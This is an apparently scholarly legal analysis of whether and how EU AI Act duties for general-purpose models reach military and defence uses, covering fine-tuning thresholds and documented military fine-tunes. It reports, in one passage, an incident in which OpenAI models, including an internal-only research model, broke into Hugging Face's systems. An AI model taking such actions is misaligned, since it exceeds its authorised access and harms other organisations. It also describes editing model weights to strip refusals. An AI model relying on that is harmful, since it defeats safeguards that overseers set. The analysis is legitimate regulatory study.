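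A few risks might arise only in military use and still affect the whole Union. For example, the armed forces of several Member States might use air defence software from different contractors, all built on the same model. A flaw in that model might cause all the software to make the same mistake about whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, which could endanger public security across Europe. On the wording of Article 55, the provider should assess this risk if it is reasonably foreseeable. The provider could still argue that Article 2(3) excludes the risk, and only the Court of Justice could settle this.

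Assessing such a risk interferes much less with the ministry than mitigating it might. The developer can test its own model for errors in recognising aircraft without controlling what any army does, though it may know little about how armies use the model. It can also correct the errors for all customers as part of ordinary product development. But if the AI Office required the developer to monitor the ministry's requests or cut off its access, the Office would be controlling military use, which the exclusion is meant to prevent.

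A sensible interpretation would therefore require the developer to assess the risk and fix what it can in the model, without making it responsible for controlling how the ministry uses the model. Article 55 does not make this distinction, since "assess and mitigate" is a single duty. The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for it, because they call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the systemic risks.

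The duty to report serious incidents could cause more disputes, because a single death can make an incident serious, while a systemic risk must be large in scale. Suppose a fault in the model causes the planning tool to send a convoy down the wrong road, and two soldiers die. The European Commission counts any malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to such harm as a serious incident, and its guidelines make no exception for military use. On that view, the developer would have to report the deaths to the AI Office if it learned of them. The developer could reply that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for AI systems, and that the system in this case is outside the Act. This argument has some merit, because the Commission had to adapt a definition written for systems to apply it to models.

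### What officials and commentators have said

Few statements address this question directly. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices explain how the exclusion applies to systems, but its guidelines on duties for general-purpose AI models do not discuss it. The Service Desk's explanation of which models the Act covers mentions the exclusion for scientific research but not the one for defence. These omissions are consistent with the view that the exclusion in Article 2(3) does not apply to models, but the Commission has not said so explicitly.

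Legal scholars have mostly written about systems. Vogiatzoglou's analysis of the national security exception discusses AI systems and the firms that develop them. Hermanns and colleagues list "military, defence or national security purposes" among the exemptions from the Act without saying whether this includes models. Ho-Dac expects the Act to affect defence through dual-use systems, such as those built into drones, and possibly through the influence of its values on European policy towards autonomous weapons. Even *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the exclusion of systems as a reason for leaving out defence and does not discuss which obligations model providers still have.

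Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, states more directly in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* that when a defence manufacturer sells a product with mixed purposes, the general-purpose AI duties "fall separately on the model provider". This is consistent with the text of the Act, but it is a summary by a company that benefits if customers believe they have duties to manage. It also concerns products with a civilian use, which are the easier case.

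Press reports tend to describe the exclusion more broadly than the Act does. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, wrote that the Act does "not cover military or national security uses at all". The article concerned a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Constantin concluded that in Europe the same dispute "would have no regulator to reach".

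Constantin is largely right about the dispute. The AI Office has no power to decide which military uses a developer must allow, and a European developer that refused to allow a use would have to rely mainly on its contract. But the AI Office would still regulate the developer, and if the developer removed safeguards from its model to satisfy a ministry, the office could ask whether it had reassessed the systemic risks. Lingevičius was more careful in the interview with Besliu, saying that the exemption leaves military AI development and use "largely outside regulation".

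The Court of Justice could rule on whether the exclusion covers models if the Commission fined a provider for leaving military uses out of its risk assessment. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Article 101 gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction to review it. A Member State could also challenge a decision that cut its armed forces off from a model. Either case would take years, and a provider that wants to keep its defence contracts and stay on good terms with the AI Office may prefer to settle privately.

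## Defence-only versions and models that never reach the open market

The developer that sold its model to an insurance company and a defence ministry supplied both with the same product. A ministry may instead want a version with extra training for military use and fewer refusals, running on a network that no civilian can reach. The developer could then argue that this version never reached the open market and that Chapter V does not apply to it.

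The argument that a defence-only version falls outside Chapter V of the AI Act usually fails if the original developer made the version, because the European Commission treats it as part of the model already on the market. The argument is more likely to succeed if the developer trained a separate model and never offered it to civilians. Makers of narrow weapons models do not need the argument, since Chapter V covers only general-purpose models.

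### One model, many versions

The AI Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins. In paragraph 22 of its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission acknowledges that the line is hard to draw because developers distil models (train a smaller one to imitate a larger one), quantise them (store their parameters less precisely) and merge their weights. The Commission therefore interprets a model's lifecycle broadly, starting with the large pre-training run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider, or others on its behalf, later develops from that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models", even after the model has reached the market.

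To make a typical defence version, a developer trains a finished model further on military manuals, makes it refuse fewer requests and perhaps shrinks it to run on a vehicle's computer. Because this involves no new large pre-training run, the result still counts as the same model that the developer sells to civilian customers.

The AI Office considered a narrower rule in its draft guidelines. According to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft would have treated a provider's changes to its own model as creating a new one if they used more than a third of the original training compute. For systemic-risk models, the test would have been whether the changes significantly altered that risk. A defence version without safeguards might have counted as a separate model under that test, and its developer could have argued that it had never reached the Union market. The final guidelines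 apply the one-third test only to changes by someone other than the provider.

Under the broad view, a military version could also move a developer's civilian model into the upper tier. The presumption of systemic risk depends on cumulative training compute, so the European Commission wants providers to monitor it throughout a model's lifecycle. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 on a version for a navy. The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines, read literally, then place the whole model in the upper tier, including the unchanged civilian version. The Commission does not discuss such a case, and the developer could contest the classification.

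### Versions that refuse fewer requests

Under the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories assessing a model's systemic risk must cover all its relevant versions in aggregate, including the most advanced ones with few or no safety mitigations.

Suppose the public version of a model refuses to look for weaknesses in a power station's control software, but the defence version complies. A developer that tested only the public version would learn little about what the model can do. The glossary requires the developer to assess what the model could do if it did not refuse.

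A signatory should therefore know what its model can do without refusals before any ministry asks for a defence version. Such a version mainly changes the assessment of mitigations. The developer can no longer cite refusals as the reason the risk is acceptable, so it needs other safeguards, such as vetting users, limiting access and protecting the weights against theft.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also affects when a developer must reassess a model. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, for example by development stage or user access, and a defence release may change both. They need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They must also review their Framework, the document describing how they manage systemic risk, if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One listed ground is that safeguards have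 become "materially less effective" and the risks have changed materially as a result, so a developer that deliberately removed refusals would have to consider whether this applied. The Framework must also describe whether and how input from governments influences decisions to proceed with a model, which would include pressure from a defence ministry.

The word "relevant" leaves some room for a developer to argue that a version on one isolated military network has no bearing on risks at Union level. This is hard to accept if someone who stole the weights would have a capable model without safeguards. Providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, are not bound by its glossary, but the European Commission expects every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess the model continuously throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle includes the defence version, so the result should be much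 the same for them.

### A variant on an EU ministry's own servers

If the developer installs the defence version in a member state's defence ministry, on servers with no internet connection, Chapter V almost certainly covers it because it belongs to a model already on the market. The version would probably pass the market test even on its own, because the European Commission's examples include a model that reaches the Union market "by being copied onto a customer's own infrastructure". The definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, but not an offer to the public.

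The developer has to update its technical documentation, apply its copyright policy to any new training data and include the version in its risk assessment. Monitoring is harder than for a public chatbot, where the company can study the requests it receives. When the model runs on isolated servers, the developer learns only what the ministry tells it. Chapter V does not require the ministry to share anything, so the developer would have to secure this information by contract. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognise that cooperation with licensees may involve such agreements.

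Installing the model on the ministry's servers does not determine whether the developer must also assess harms that could arise only in the ministry's operations. The lifecycle rule covers only work by the provider or on its behalf, so it does not cover retraining of the ministry's copy by its own staff.

### A classified variant for a non-EU military

If the developer supplies a secret variant of its public model to the armed forces of a country outside the Union, which run it on their own networks at home, it almost certainly does not place that variant on the Union market. As Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, counts supply only when a product is "intended for end use on the Union market".

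The variant still matters for the duties the developer already has from selling the public version in Europe. Under the lifecycle rule, the variant is a later stage of the same model, and the European Commission makes no exception for work done for foreign customers. The developer therefore probably has to consider the variant when it assesses risks at Union level. The EU is more concerned with what would happen if the variant leaked than with what the foreign army does with it.

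This second conclusion is likely but far from certain. Foreign secrecy law may prevent the developer from describing the variant to the AI Office, and the Commission has not explained what a provider should do in that case. The developer may also be unable to meet its duty to protect the model against cyberattack, since the foreign army may control the servers.

However, if the developer does a new pre-training run for the foreign army and supplies the resulting model only outside the Union, Chapter V does not apply unless a customer brings the model into the Union inside a system. The developer then becomes the provider unless it has excluded the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". Under paragraphs 53 to 56 of the European Commission's guidelines, the exclusion must cover integration into systems meant for the Union.

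If the developer has done so, an American contractor that supplies a command system to a European army could itself be responsible for the technical documentation of a model it did not train. The contractor could argue that supplying a purely military system cannot trigger duties for the model, but a careful contractor would ask for the documentation before signing.

A foreign army might also use the model at a base in Germany. That use would take place in the Union, but it is unclear whether the base belongs to the "Union market".

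### A model trained only for one EU ministry

Suppose a European company pre-trains a new model for a member state's defence ministry, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and sells it to nobody else. The model has no civilian version, so its purpose is exclusively military. A court's decision is harder to predict in this case than in the other four.

Whether Chapter V applies could depend on the contract, even for the same weights on the same servers, because the contract affects who counts as the provider. A ministry that commissions a model as its own and keeps it for its own use never places it on the market, so it does not become a provider. The company that built the model could argue that it is only a contractor, and it would probably be right. But if the company develops the model as its own product, under its own name, and licenses a copy to the ministry, it supplies a model for use in the Union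 in return for payment, which makes it a provider on the wording of the Act.

Even in the second situation, the company has better arguments than a developer with civilian customers. A court might find it pointless to exclude a military system but regulate a model that exists only to run it. The government could also rely more plausibly on Article 346 of the Treaty, which protects national measures on the production of war material. The public summary of training data might also reveal something about what the army knows.

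There are also reasons to think the rules cover defence-only models. Article 2(3) excludes only AI systems, not models, and the market test does not depend on who the customer is. Giving only soldiers access would not keep a model out of the systemic-risk tier either, because the European Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason against that classification.

The wording therefore favours coverage if the company licenses its own model, but a court would be only slightly more likely than not to agree. The AI Office would be unlikely to choose this as an early enforcement case, because the government concerned would probably side with the company.

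A ministry that trains a model in its own laboratory and is the model's only user is almost certainly outside Chapter V. It does not supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, and its own use of the model can trigger only the rules for AI systems.

### An unreleased model and a defence contract

A developer can also keep a model in-house, let its own staff use it and give customers only the results. The model can still count as placed on the market under Recital 97's rule on providers that build their own models into their own systems. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this rule a "legal fiction". The European Commission interprets the recital's exemption for purely internal use as never available for the most capable models.

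Lawyers disagree about how far the rules cover models that a company uses only in-house. A company could argue that such use triggers no obligations, because only systems can be "put into service". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds this unpersuasive. It argues that frontier companies generally use their models inside systems that give the models tools and permissions, and that Recital 97 then treats the models as placed on the market. Pistillo, who works there, nevertheless calls the question open and examines several exceptions, including one for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and another for research and testing before deployment.

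In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company has never released. The incident is a strong reason to want such coverage, because the model affected another company even though no customer could use it.

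However, the incident does not settle what the Act requires. A recital cannot widen an article, and Article 3(10) requires supply for distribution or use on the Union market. Own use must take place in the Union, so a company whose engineers used the model only in California could argue that it had not put the model into service in the Union.

If a company in the Union uses an unreleased model to analyse satellite images for a member state's defence ministry and delivers only written reports, Chapter V probably covers the model. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", and here the service is the analysis. This conclusion is moderately certain at best, because the ministry never receives a model and the system that produces the reports is purely military.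 If the customer were a non-EU army and all the work took place outside the Union, Chapter V would probably not apply.

In two situations, there is little doubt that the rules apply to an unreleased model. If it comes from the same pre-training run as a released model, the European Commission regards the two as the same model. If the company intends to release it later, some duties begin during development, including, in the Commission's view, the duty to assess systemic risks.

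### A specialised weapons model

A model trained on simulations of airflow and detonations that only proposes warhead shapes would almost certainly fall outside Chapter V, however dangerous it is, because it cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's example of a weather model also covers models of other "physical systems".

The closest detailed study concerns biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, structure and function, and fills in whichever parts the user leaves out. The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged, subjectively by their own account, that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation.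 They would like the Act to cover ESM3, but conclude that the model "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated".

The main obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model is that it does not communicate in human language, so it does not seem to meet the Commission's indicative criterion. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act itself is less clear, because it does not define "significant generality", and a model that can perform many different tasks within biology might qualify. Recital 98 also treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion.

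Compute may be a second obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which is freely available. This would be ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but it looks too high for a model of that size. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025) reproduces the Commission's rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, the result is about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better.

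Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission might be able to designate ESM3, because the Annex XIII criteria mention biological sequences. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would first have to accept that generality within biology is enough to qualify. The case for designating a warhead model would be even weaker, because such a model performs fewer distinct tasks and Annex XIII does not single out weapons data.

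A model built for military use can still be general-purpose. The European Commission accepts that a model can be general-purpose even if its developer has "fine-tuned, or otherwise modified" it to be particularly good at one task. If a developer further trains its own large language model to recommend targets, and the model can still write reports, translate and program, it remains general-purpose. This is fairly certain, and the same would be true of a targeting assistant built on a commercial chatbot's model. The developer of the warhead model, by contrast, would have no duties under Chapter V.

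## Defence fine-tunes and the downstream-modifier rule

When a developer gives its own model extra military training, the result usually counts as part of the model it already sells. Often, though, a defence contractor or ministry obtains a copy of a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples such as doctrine, manuals and staff papers. If the contractor or ministry is separate from the original provider and does not act on its behalf, it is a downstream modifier. Whether it also becomes a provider, with duties of its own, depends mostly on how much compute it uses. The military fine-tunes documented so far almost certainly used far too little compute for that to happen.

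The AI Act itself barely deals with such modifiers. Article 25 turns a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system into its provider, but the Act has no equivalent rule for models. Recital 109 says that, when someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, the obligations for providers "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", but it does not specify whose obligations these are. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) gives two possible readings. Either only the original provider has duties, or anyone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version.

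Hacker and Holweg find the arguments for making modifiers responsible much stronger. The original provider often knows nothing about the fine-tuning. The recital also refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if only one company had any. And if modifiers had no duties, a company could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. The European Commission (2025) also accepts that modifiers can become providers, but only when the modification is significant (paragraphs 57 to 68 of its guidelines on general-purpose models, or 60 to 71 in the July 2025 version).

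### The test and the one-third mark

Under paragraph 59, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product, but paragraph 59 does not include purpose. A contractor that modifies a civilian model for military use therefore does not become its provider unless the modification significantly changes at least one of the three properties in paragraph 59.

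Paragraph 60 uses compute as an indicator of significant change. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, calls the test in paragraph 59 the "core materiality test" and the one-third threshold a rule of thumb.

A contractor may not know how much compute the original model took, because the provider has not disclosed it. If the contractor cannot estimate the figure either, paragraph 61 substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

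- For a systemic-risk model, the mark is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fallback limit can be much stricter than the actual one. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just short of the systemic-risk threshold. A contractor that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. For a contractor that neither knows nor can estimate the figure, the limit is about a ninetieth of that. Before training begins, a careful contractor would ask the provider for the figure or estimate it using the methods in the annexes to the guidelines.

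### Duties above the mark

A modifier above the threshold has the ordinary duties of a provider, but only for what it changed. Under paragraph 65, it must document the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary cover only the data it added. A modifier established outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities and treats it as a systemic-risk model too. The modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. Paragraph 65 limits the documentation to the modification, but the Commission sets no such limit on the risk assessment, so a contractor would apparently have to evaluate the whole modified model.

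artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the rule as effectively transferring obligations from the original provider to the modifier. That is true of the modified version, but the original provider keeps its duties for its own model. The European Commission's FAQ presents the limits on the modifier's duties as support for innovation.

Whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if they place the modified model on the Union market, however much compute they use. A ministry that fine-tunes its own copy for its own staff is therefore almost certainly outside Chapter V, as is one that trains a model for itself. A contractor that sells the modified model to the ministry supplies it in return for payment, but if the ministry is its only customer, the contractor can make the same uncertain arguments as a company that trains a new model for one ministry.

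### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it a systemic-risk model. A third of that is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model has 100 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word). A defence contractor licenses a copy and fine-tunes it on 10^9 tokens of military text, roughly the length of 7,500 books of 100,000 words each. The Commission's rule of thumb (six × parameters × tokens) gives:

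6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

This is one hundred-thousandth of the original compute. The table shows how much further the contractor would have to go.

| Tokens used in fine-tuning | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 6 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
| 10^12 | 6 × 10^23 | 1% |
| 3.3 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 33% |

For a dense model, the rule amounts to comparing token counts, because the number of parameters stays the same. The original compute corresponds to 10^14 tokens, so the contractor would have to train on more than 33 trillion. Each pass over the same text counts, but even a hundred passes would require 330 billion tokens of military text. If the fallback threshold applied, the contractor would still need about 5.6 trillion tokens.

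The formula covers ordinary training on text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from their scores, takes additional compute to generate those attempts. A contractor that relied heavily on it could reach the threshold with less text, but would still have to use a third as much compute as a frontier developer did.

### Fine-tuning through the provider's interface

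The one-third test applies only if the contractor or ministry is the one that modifies the model. In a footnote to paragraph 57, the European Commission says that who modified the model needs to be assessed case by case, and that an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights", giving fine-tuning through an API as an example.

With a hosted fine-tuning service, such as those offered by OpenAI and Amazon, a customer uploads its training examples and the provider trains the model on its own computers. The customer can send requests to the resulting version but usually never receives its weights. If a ministry fine-tunes a model this way on its staff manuals, the provider probably counts as the one that modified the model, because it stores and runs the new version and can switch it off. The new version would then be part of the provider's existing model, even if the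 fine-tuning took almost no compute.

But the ministry chose the data and the purpose, and the provider may never have looked at either. The footnote could be read to make the ministry the modifier. Treating the provider as the modifier would also bring the manuals into the provider's public training summary, which the ministry may not want. The Commission does not discuss this.

A ministry with classified data is more likely to want the weights on its own servers. If its own staff or a contractor then does the training, control of the weights suggests that the ministry or contractor is the modifier, and the one-third test applies. If the provider's engineers do the training on the ministry's servers, the ministry controls the weights but the people doing the work act for the provider. The provider is then the better candidate for modifier, because the Commission defines a downstream actor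 as one that does not act on the original provider's behalf.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Who probably has provider duties for the modified version |
|---|---|
| The provider, through its API or with its own engineers | The original provider, whatever the compute |
| A contractor with its own copy, below the mark | Nobody |
| A contractor with its own copy, above the mark, that sells the result in the Union | The contractor, for its modification |
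| A ministry with its own copy, for its own use | Nobody |

### Documented military fine-tunes

The best-documented military fine-tunes come from American companies working for US forces, but they are still the best evidence of how much training a military fine-tune needs and how much it changes the model.

In November 2024, Meta announced that defence contractors and other companies were adapting its open-weight Llama models for the US government. According to Fortune (2024), Oracle was adapting Llama to bring together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Scale AI, a data and defence company, was fine-tuning it for national security missions. Scale AI's Defense Llama is built on Llama 3. According to Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, the model's uses include planning operations and analysing targets, and it is available only in controlled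 US government environments.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Scale AI trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies in line with the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict. The company used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then human feedback to adjust the model's tone. One aim was to reduce refusals. Tadross, who led the work, said that an officer would slam the laptop closed if the model told them to seek a diplomatic solution during an exercise.

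These accounts do not show how much Defense Llama differs from Llama 3. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* calls the training dataset "vast" but does not give its size there. The Intercept (2024) asked weapons experts about an answer that Scale AI had used to advertise the model. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of Armament Research Services, called it "generic to the point of uselessness to almost any user". Scale AI replied that the example was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions, and did not represent the deployed model's output.

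EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for soldiers' laptops and other local devices, has published more. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records. Language models wrote the records from military documents and websites, and another model checked them. Training for the final version made ten passes through the data.

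The company tested EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5, then one of the best models available, on four sets of questions covering combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning effort, for twelve comparisons in total. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three, GPT-5 did significantly better in two, and seven showed no significant difference. Some of those seven are weak evidence that the models perform equally well, because the tests were small. At medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner 20B's error on the medical questions was 32% higher than GPT-5's, but the difference was not significant. On general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, EdgeRunner 20B did about as well as the original gpt-oss-20b, with one significant loss in eighteen comparisons. It would therefore still be a general-purpose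 model if gpt-oss-20b is one.

FitzGerald and colleagues do not state the compute, but their data allow a rough upper limit. If every record had filled the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, ten passes would have come to about 6.6 × 10^10 tokens. With 20 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk. The final run probably used much less, because most questions and answers are shorter and gpt-oss-20b does not use all its parameters for each token. The estimate excludes the compute used to generate the data and to carry out more than 40 trial runs.

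### Refusals

The same company later measured how often models refuse military questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Answer rates varied widely among the 31 public models, with DeepSeek R1 answering 66.7% of the questions and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

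EdgeRunner 20B answered 3.0% of the questions, the same as gpt-oss-20b, so its military training had made no difference to its willingness to answer. The company then edited the model's weights to reduce refusals. The edited version answered more than two-thirds of the questions, but its average score on other military tasks fell by about 2%. Another of the company's models, EdgeRunner Medium, is a fine-tune of Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral AI. It answered 63.7%, but the comparison did not include the original Mistral model, so the effect of the fine-tuning is unknown.

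Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military rules such as when soldiers may engage a target and how they must treat detainees, reports refusal rates of at most 1.7%. General-purpose models scored between 81% and 95% on it without military fine-tuning. The veterans deliberately picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so their results are weak evidence of how a model would behave during a soldier's ordinary day.

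EdgeRunner AI sells the models it tested, and it keeps its tests of military skill private for security reasons. The refusal result that matters most here is still credible, because the company had no commercial reason to report that its main model refused nearly everything.

### What compute misses

The EdgeRunner results fit poorly with a rule that measures change by compute. The edit that reduced refusals involved no new round of training on military data, so it would barely count towards a threshold based on training compute. Yet it changed the model's behaviour on the veterans' questions far more than training on 1.6 million records had.

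The trial runs of EdgeRunner 20B show the same weakness. On all four military tests at medium effort, a version that went through the data once performed within the margin of error of the final version, which went through it ten times. The company also compared two runs with the same amount of data but a tenfold difference in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. On the combat arms questions, the error was 35% higher than the final model's with the lower rate and more than 500% higher with the higher rate. The higher rate made the model much worse without using any extra compute.

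It is less clear that small military fine-tunes bring large gains in capability. EdgeRunner AI mainly compares EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, and that comparison does not show how much better the model became than gpt-oss-20b on military questions. The high scores in *ARMOR 2025* also suggest that general models have already learned much of the published doctrine, although knowing rules is different from planning an operation. A fine-tune on unpublished material, such as test results for a particular weapon, might add more. There is therefore good evidence that small fine-tunes can change which requests a model refuses, but weaker evidence that they change its capabilities.

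Hacker and Holweg call compute thresholds crude, but they think every alternative is crude too. For modifications, they propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the change introduces or amplifies risks. Under such a test, a contractor that removed a model's refusals could become its provider even if it used very little compute. They also argue that a company should become the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model, as already happens with high-risk systems. EdgeRunner 20B carries its maker's name and Defense Llama does not, so under this rule EdgeRunner AI would be more likely than Scale AI to count as a provider in the Union. The Commission's rule on modifiers does not mention branding, and Hacker and Holweg concede that a company could avoid their rule by choosing a neutral name.

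A risk check would be harder to apply than a numerical threshold. Before it had any duties, a contractor would have to judge whether its work had changed the model's risks enough to create them. It would also have a reason not to look too closely, since finding such a change would bring those duties.

### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission presents one-third as an "indicative criterion", so paragraph 59 allows it to treat a modification that uses less compute as significant. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion now, but intends it for a future in which modifiers use more compute, and says its approach may change. EdgeRunner AI's plans are consistent with that future. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded in 2026 that removing nearly all of a model's refusals by editing it would seriously reduce its abilities, and recommended designing military models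 from the ground up.

The final version's relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because small models have a lower threshold but take less compute to modify. Mason Hayes & Curran reported that the April 2025 draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A contractor fine-tuning a 500-billion-parameter model on 10^9 tokens would have reached that threshold, while fine-tuning a 5-billion-parameter model on the same text would have taken a hundredth of the compute. EdgeRunner 20B might also have passed the draft threshold if its compute was near the upper limit.

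The European Commission is less cautious in its FAQ than in its guidelines. The FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and that this high threshold spares most developers. A contractor below the threshold can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider.

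The Commission's reasoning about foresight offers a better defence of the rule. Paragraph 62 justifies the threshold partly because the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is plausible when the modification removes refusals. Signatories of the Code already have to assess versions of their models with few or no safeguards, so a contractor that removes refusals produces something the provider should have examined. The argument is weaker when a contractor adds knowledge the provider never had.

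### When the modifier is not a provider

If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for a systemic-risk model. The definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm, and the provider of an open-weight model can hardly call military fine-tuning unforeseeable after Defense Llama. The provider cannot know what every contractor will do, but it can fine-tune its own model on public military material and test the result. For licensed models, it can also require customers to report their modifications. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after a modification, and suggests that providers and licensees address this in their contracts. A developer that lets anyone download its weights has little chance to negotiate such terms.

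The contractor has no duties for the model, and if the finished product serves only military purposes, the military exclusion also removes any duties for the system. The Act then requires no one to protect the fine-tuned weights. EdgeRunner AI's researchers argue that models good at giving military information need state-of-the-art security, even when trained only on public data.

The gap is widest for smaller models. Suppose EdgeRunner AI sold EdgeRunner Medium to a member state's defence ministry. The original Mistral model has 24 billion parameters and is unlikely to count as a systemic-risk model, so Mistral AI would probably have no duty to assess systemic risks, including those that military fine-tuning might create. EdgeRunner AI's fine-tuning would fall far below any plausible threshold under the downstream-modifier rule. The ministry's system would be outside the Act.

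Lowering the threshold would do little to close this gap. EdgeRunner AI would then have a provider's ordinary duties for its changes, but still no duty to assess what the fine-tuned model could do. That duty would arise only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk, which would be hard to justify for a small model much less capable than frontier models.

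## What the Code's four named risks cover of military capability

The Code names four risks in Appendix 1.4 of its Safety and Security chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Each covers some of what armed forces do, but none covers ordinary guns, bombs or missiles.

Under the chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a risk can enter an assessment in two ways. The four named risks are always assessed. A signatory must also list other risks its model could pose and decide which are systemic, and conventional weapons could come in that way. For each named risk, the signatory must define tiers of measurable model capability, including at least one its model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer therefore cannot leave out tiers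 for nuclear weapons on the ground that the capability is too hard to measure.

### CBRN

The CBRN definition covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". According to Samwald and colleagues, these include a model greatly lowering the "barriers to entry for malicious actors" or greatly increasing the possible impact. The model can help at any stage, from design and acquisition to the release or use of "related weapons or materials".

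A model that helps to design a nuclear warhead, produce a nerve agent or enrich uranium is clearly covered. The definition also mentions accidents, so it extends to defensive work. If a defence laboratory used a model to plan experiments on a dangerous pathogen and the pathogen escaped, that would be a biological accident.

The word "related" ties the weapons and materials to the four CBRN categories. A model that helps an engineer design a better artillery shell or a cruise missile with a conventional warhead falls outside the definition, however many people the weapon could kill. For missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, help with fitting the nuclear warhead is covered, but help with the engine is hard to classify. Explosives are covered if they are part of a nuclear or radiological device.

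Someone could use a model to plan a drone strike on a chlorine tank. The drone and its explosives are conventional, but the strike is meant to release a toxic chemical. Under the Code's wording, this counts as a chemical attack, so a signatory should consider it. A developer that tested only its model's knowledge of laboratory work would miss this risk.

### Cyber offence

In the Code, cyber offence covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Examples include automatically finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, operational use and scaling up attacks. As with CBRN, the definition includes both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact, in this case the impact of "offensive cyber operations".

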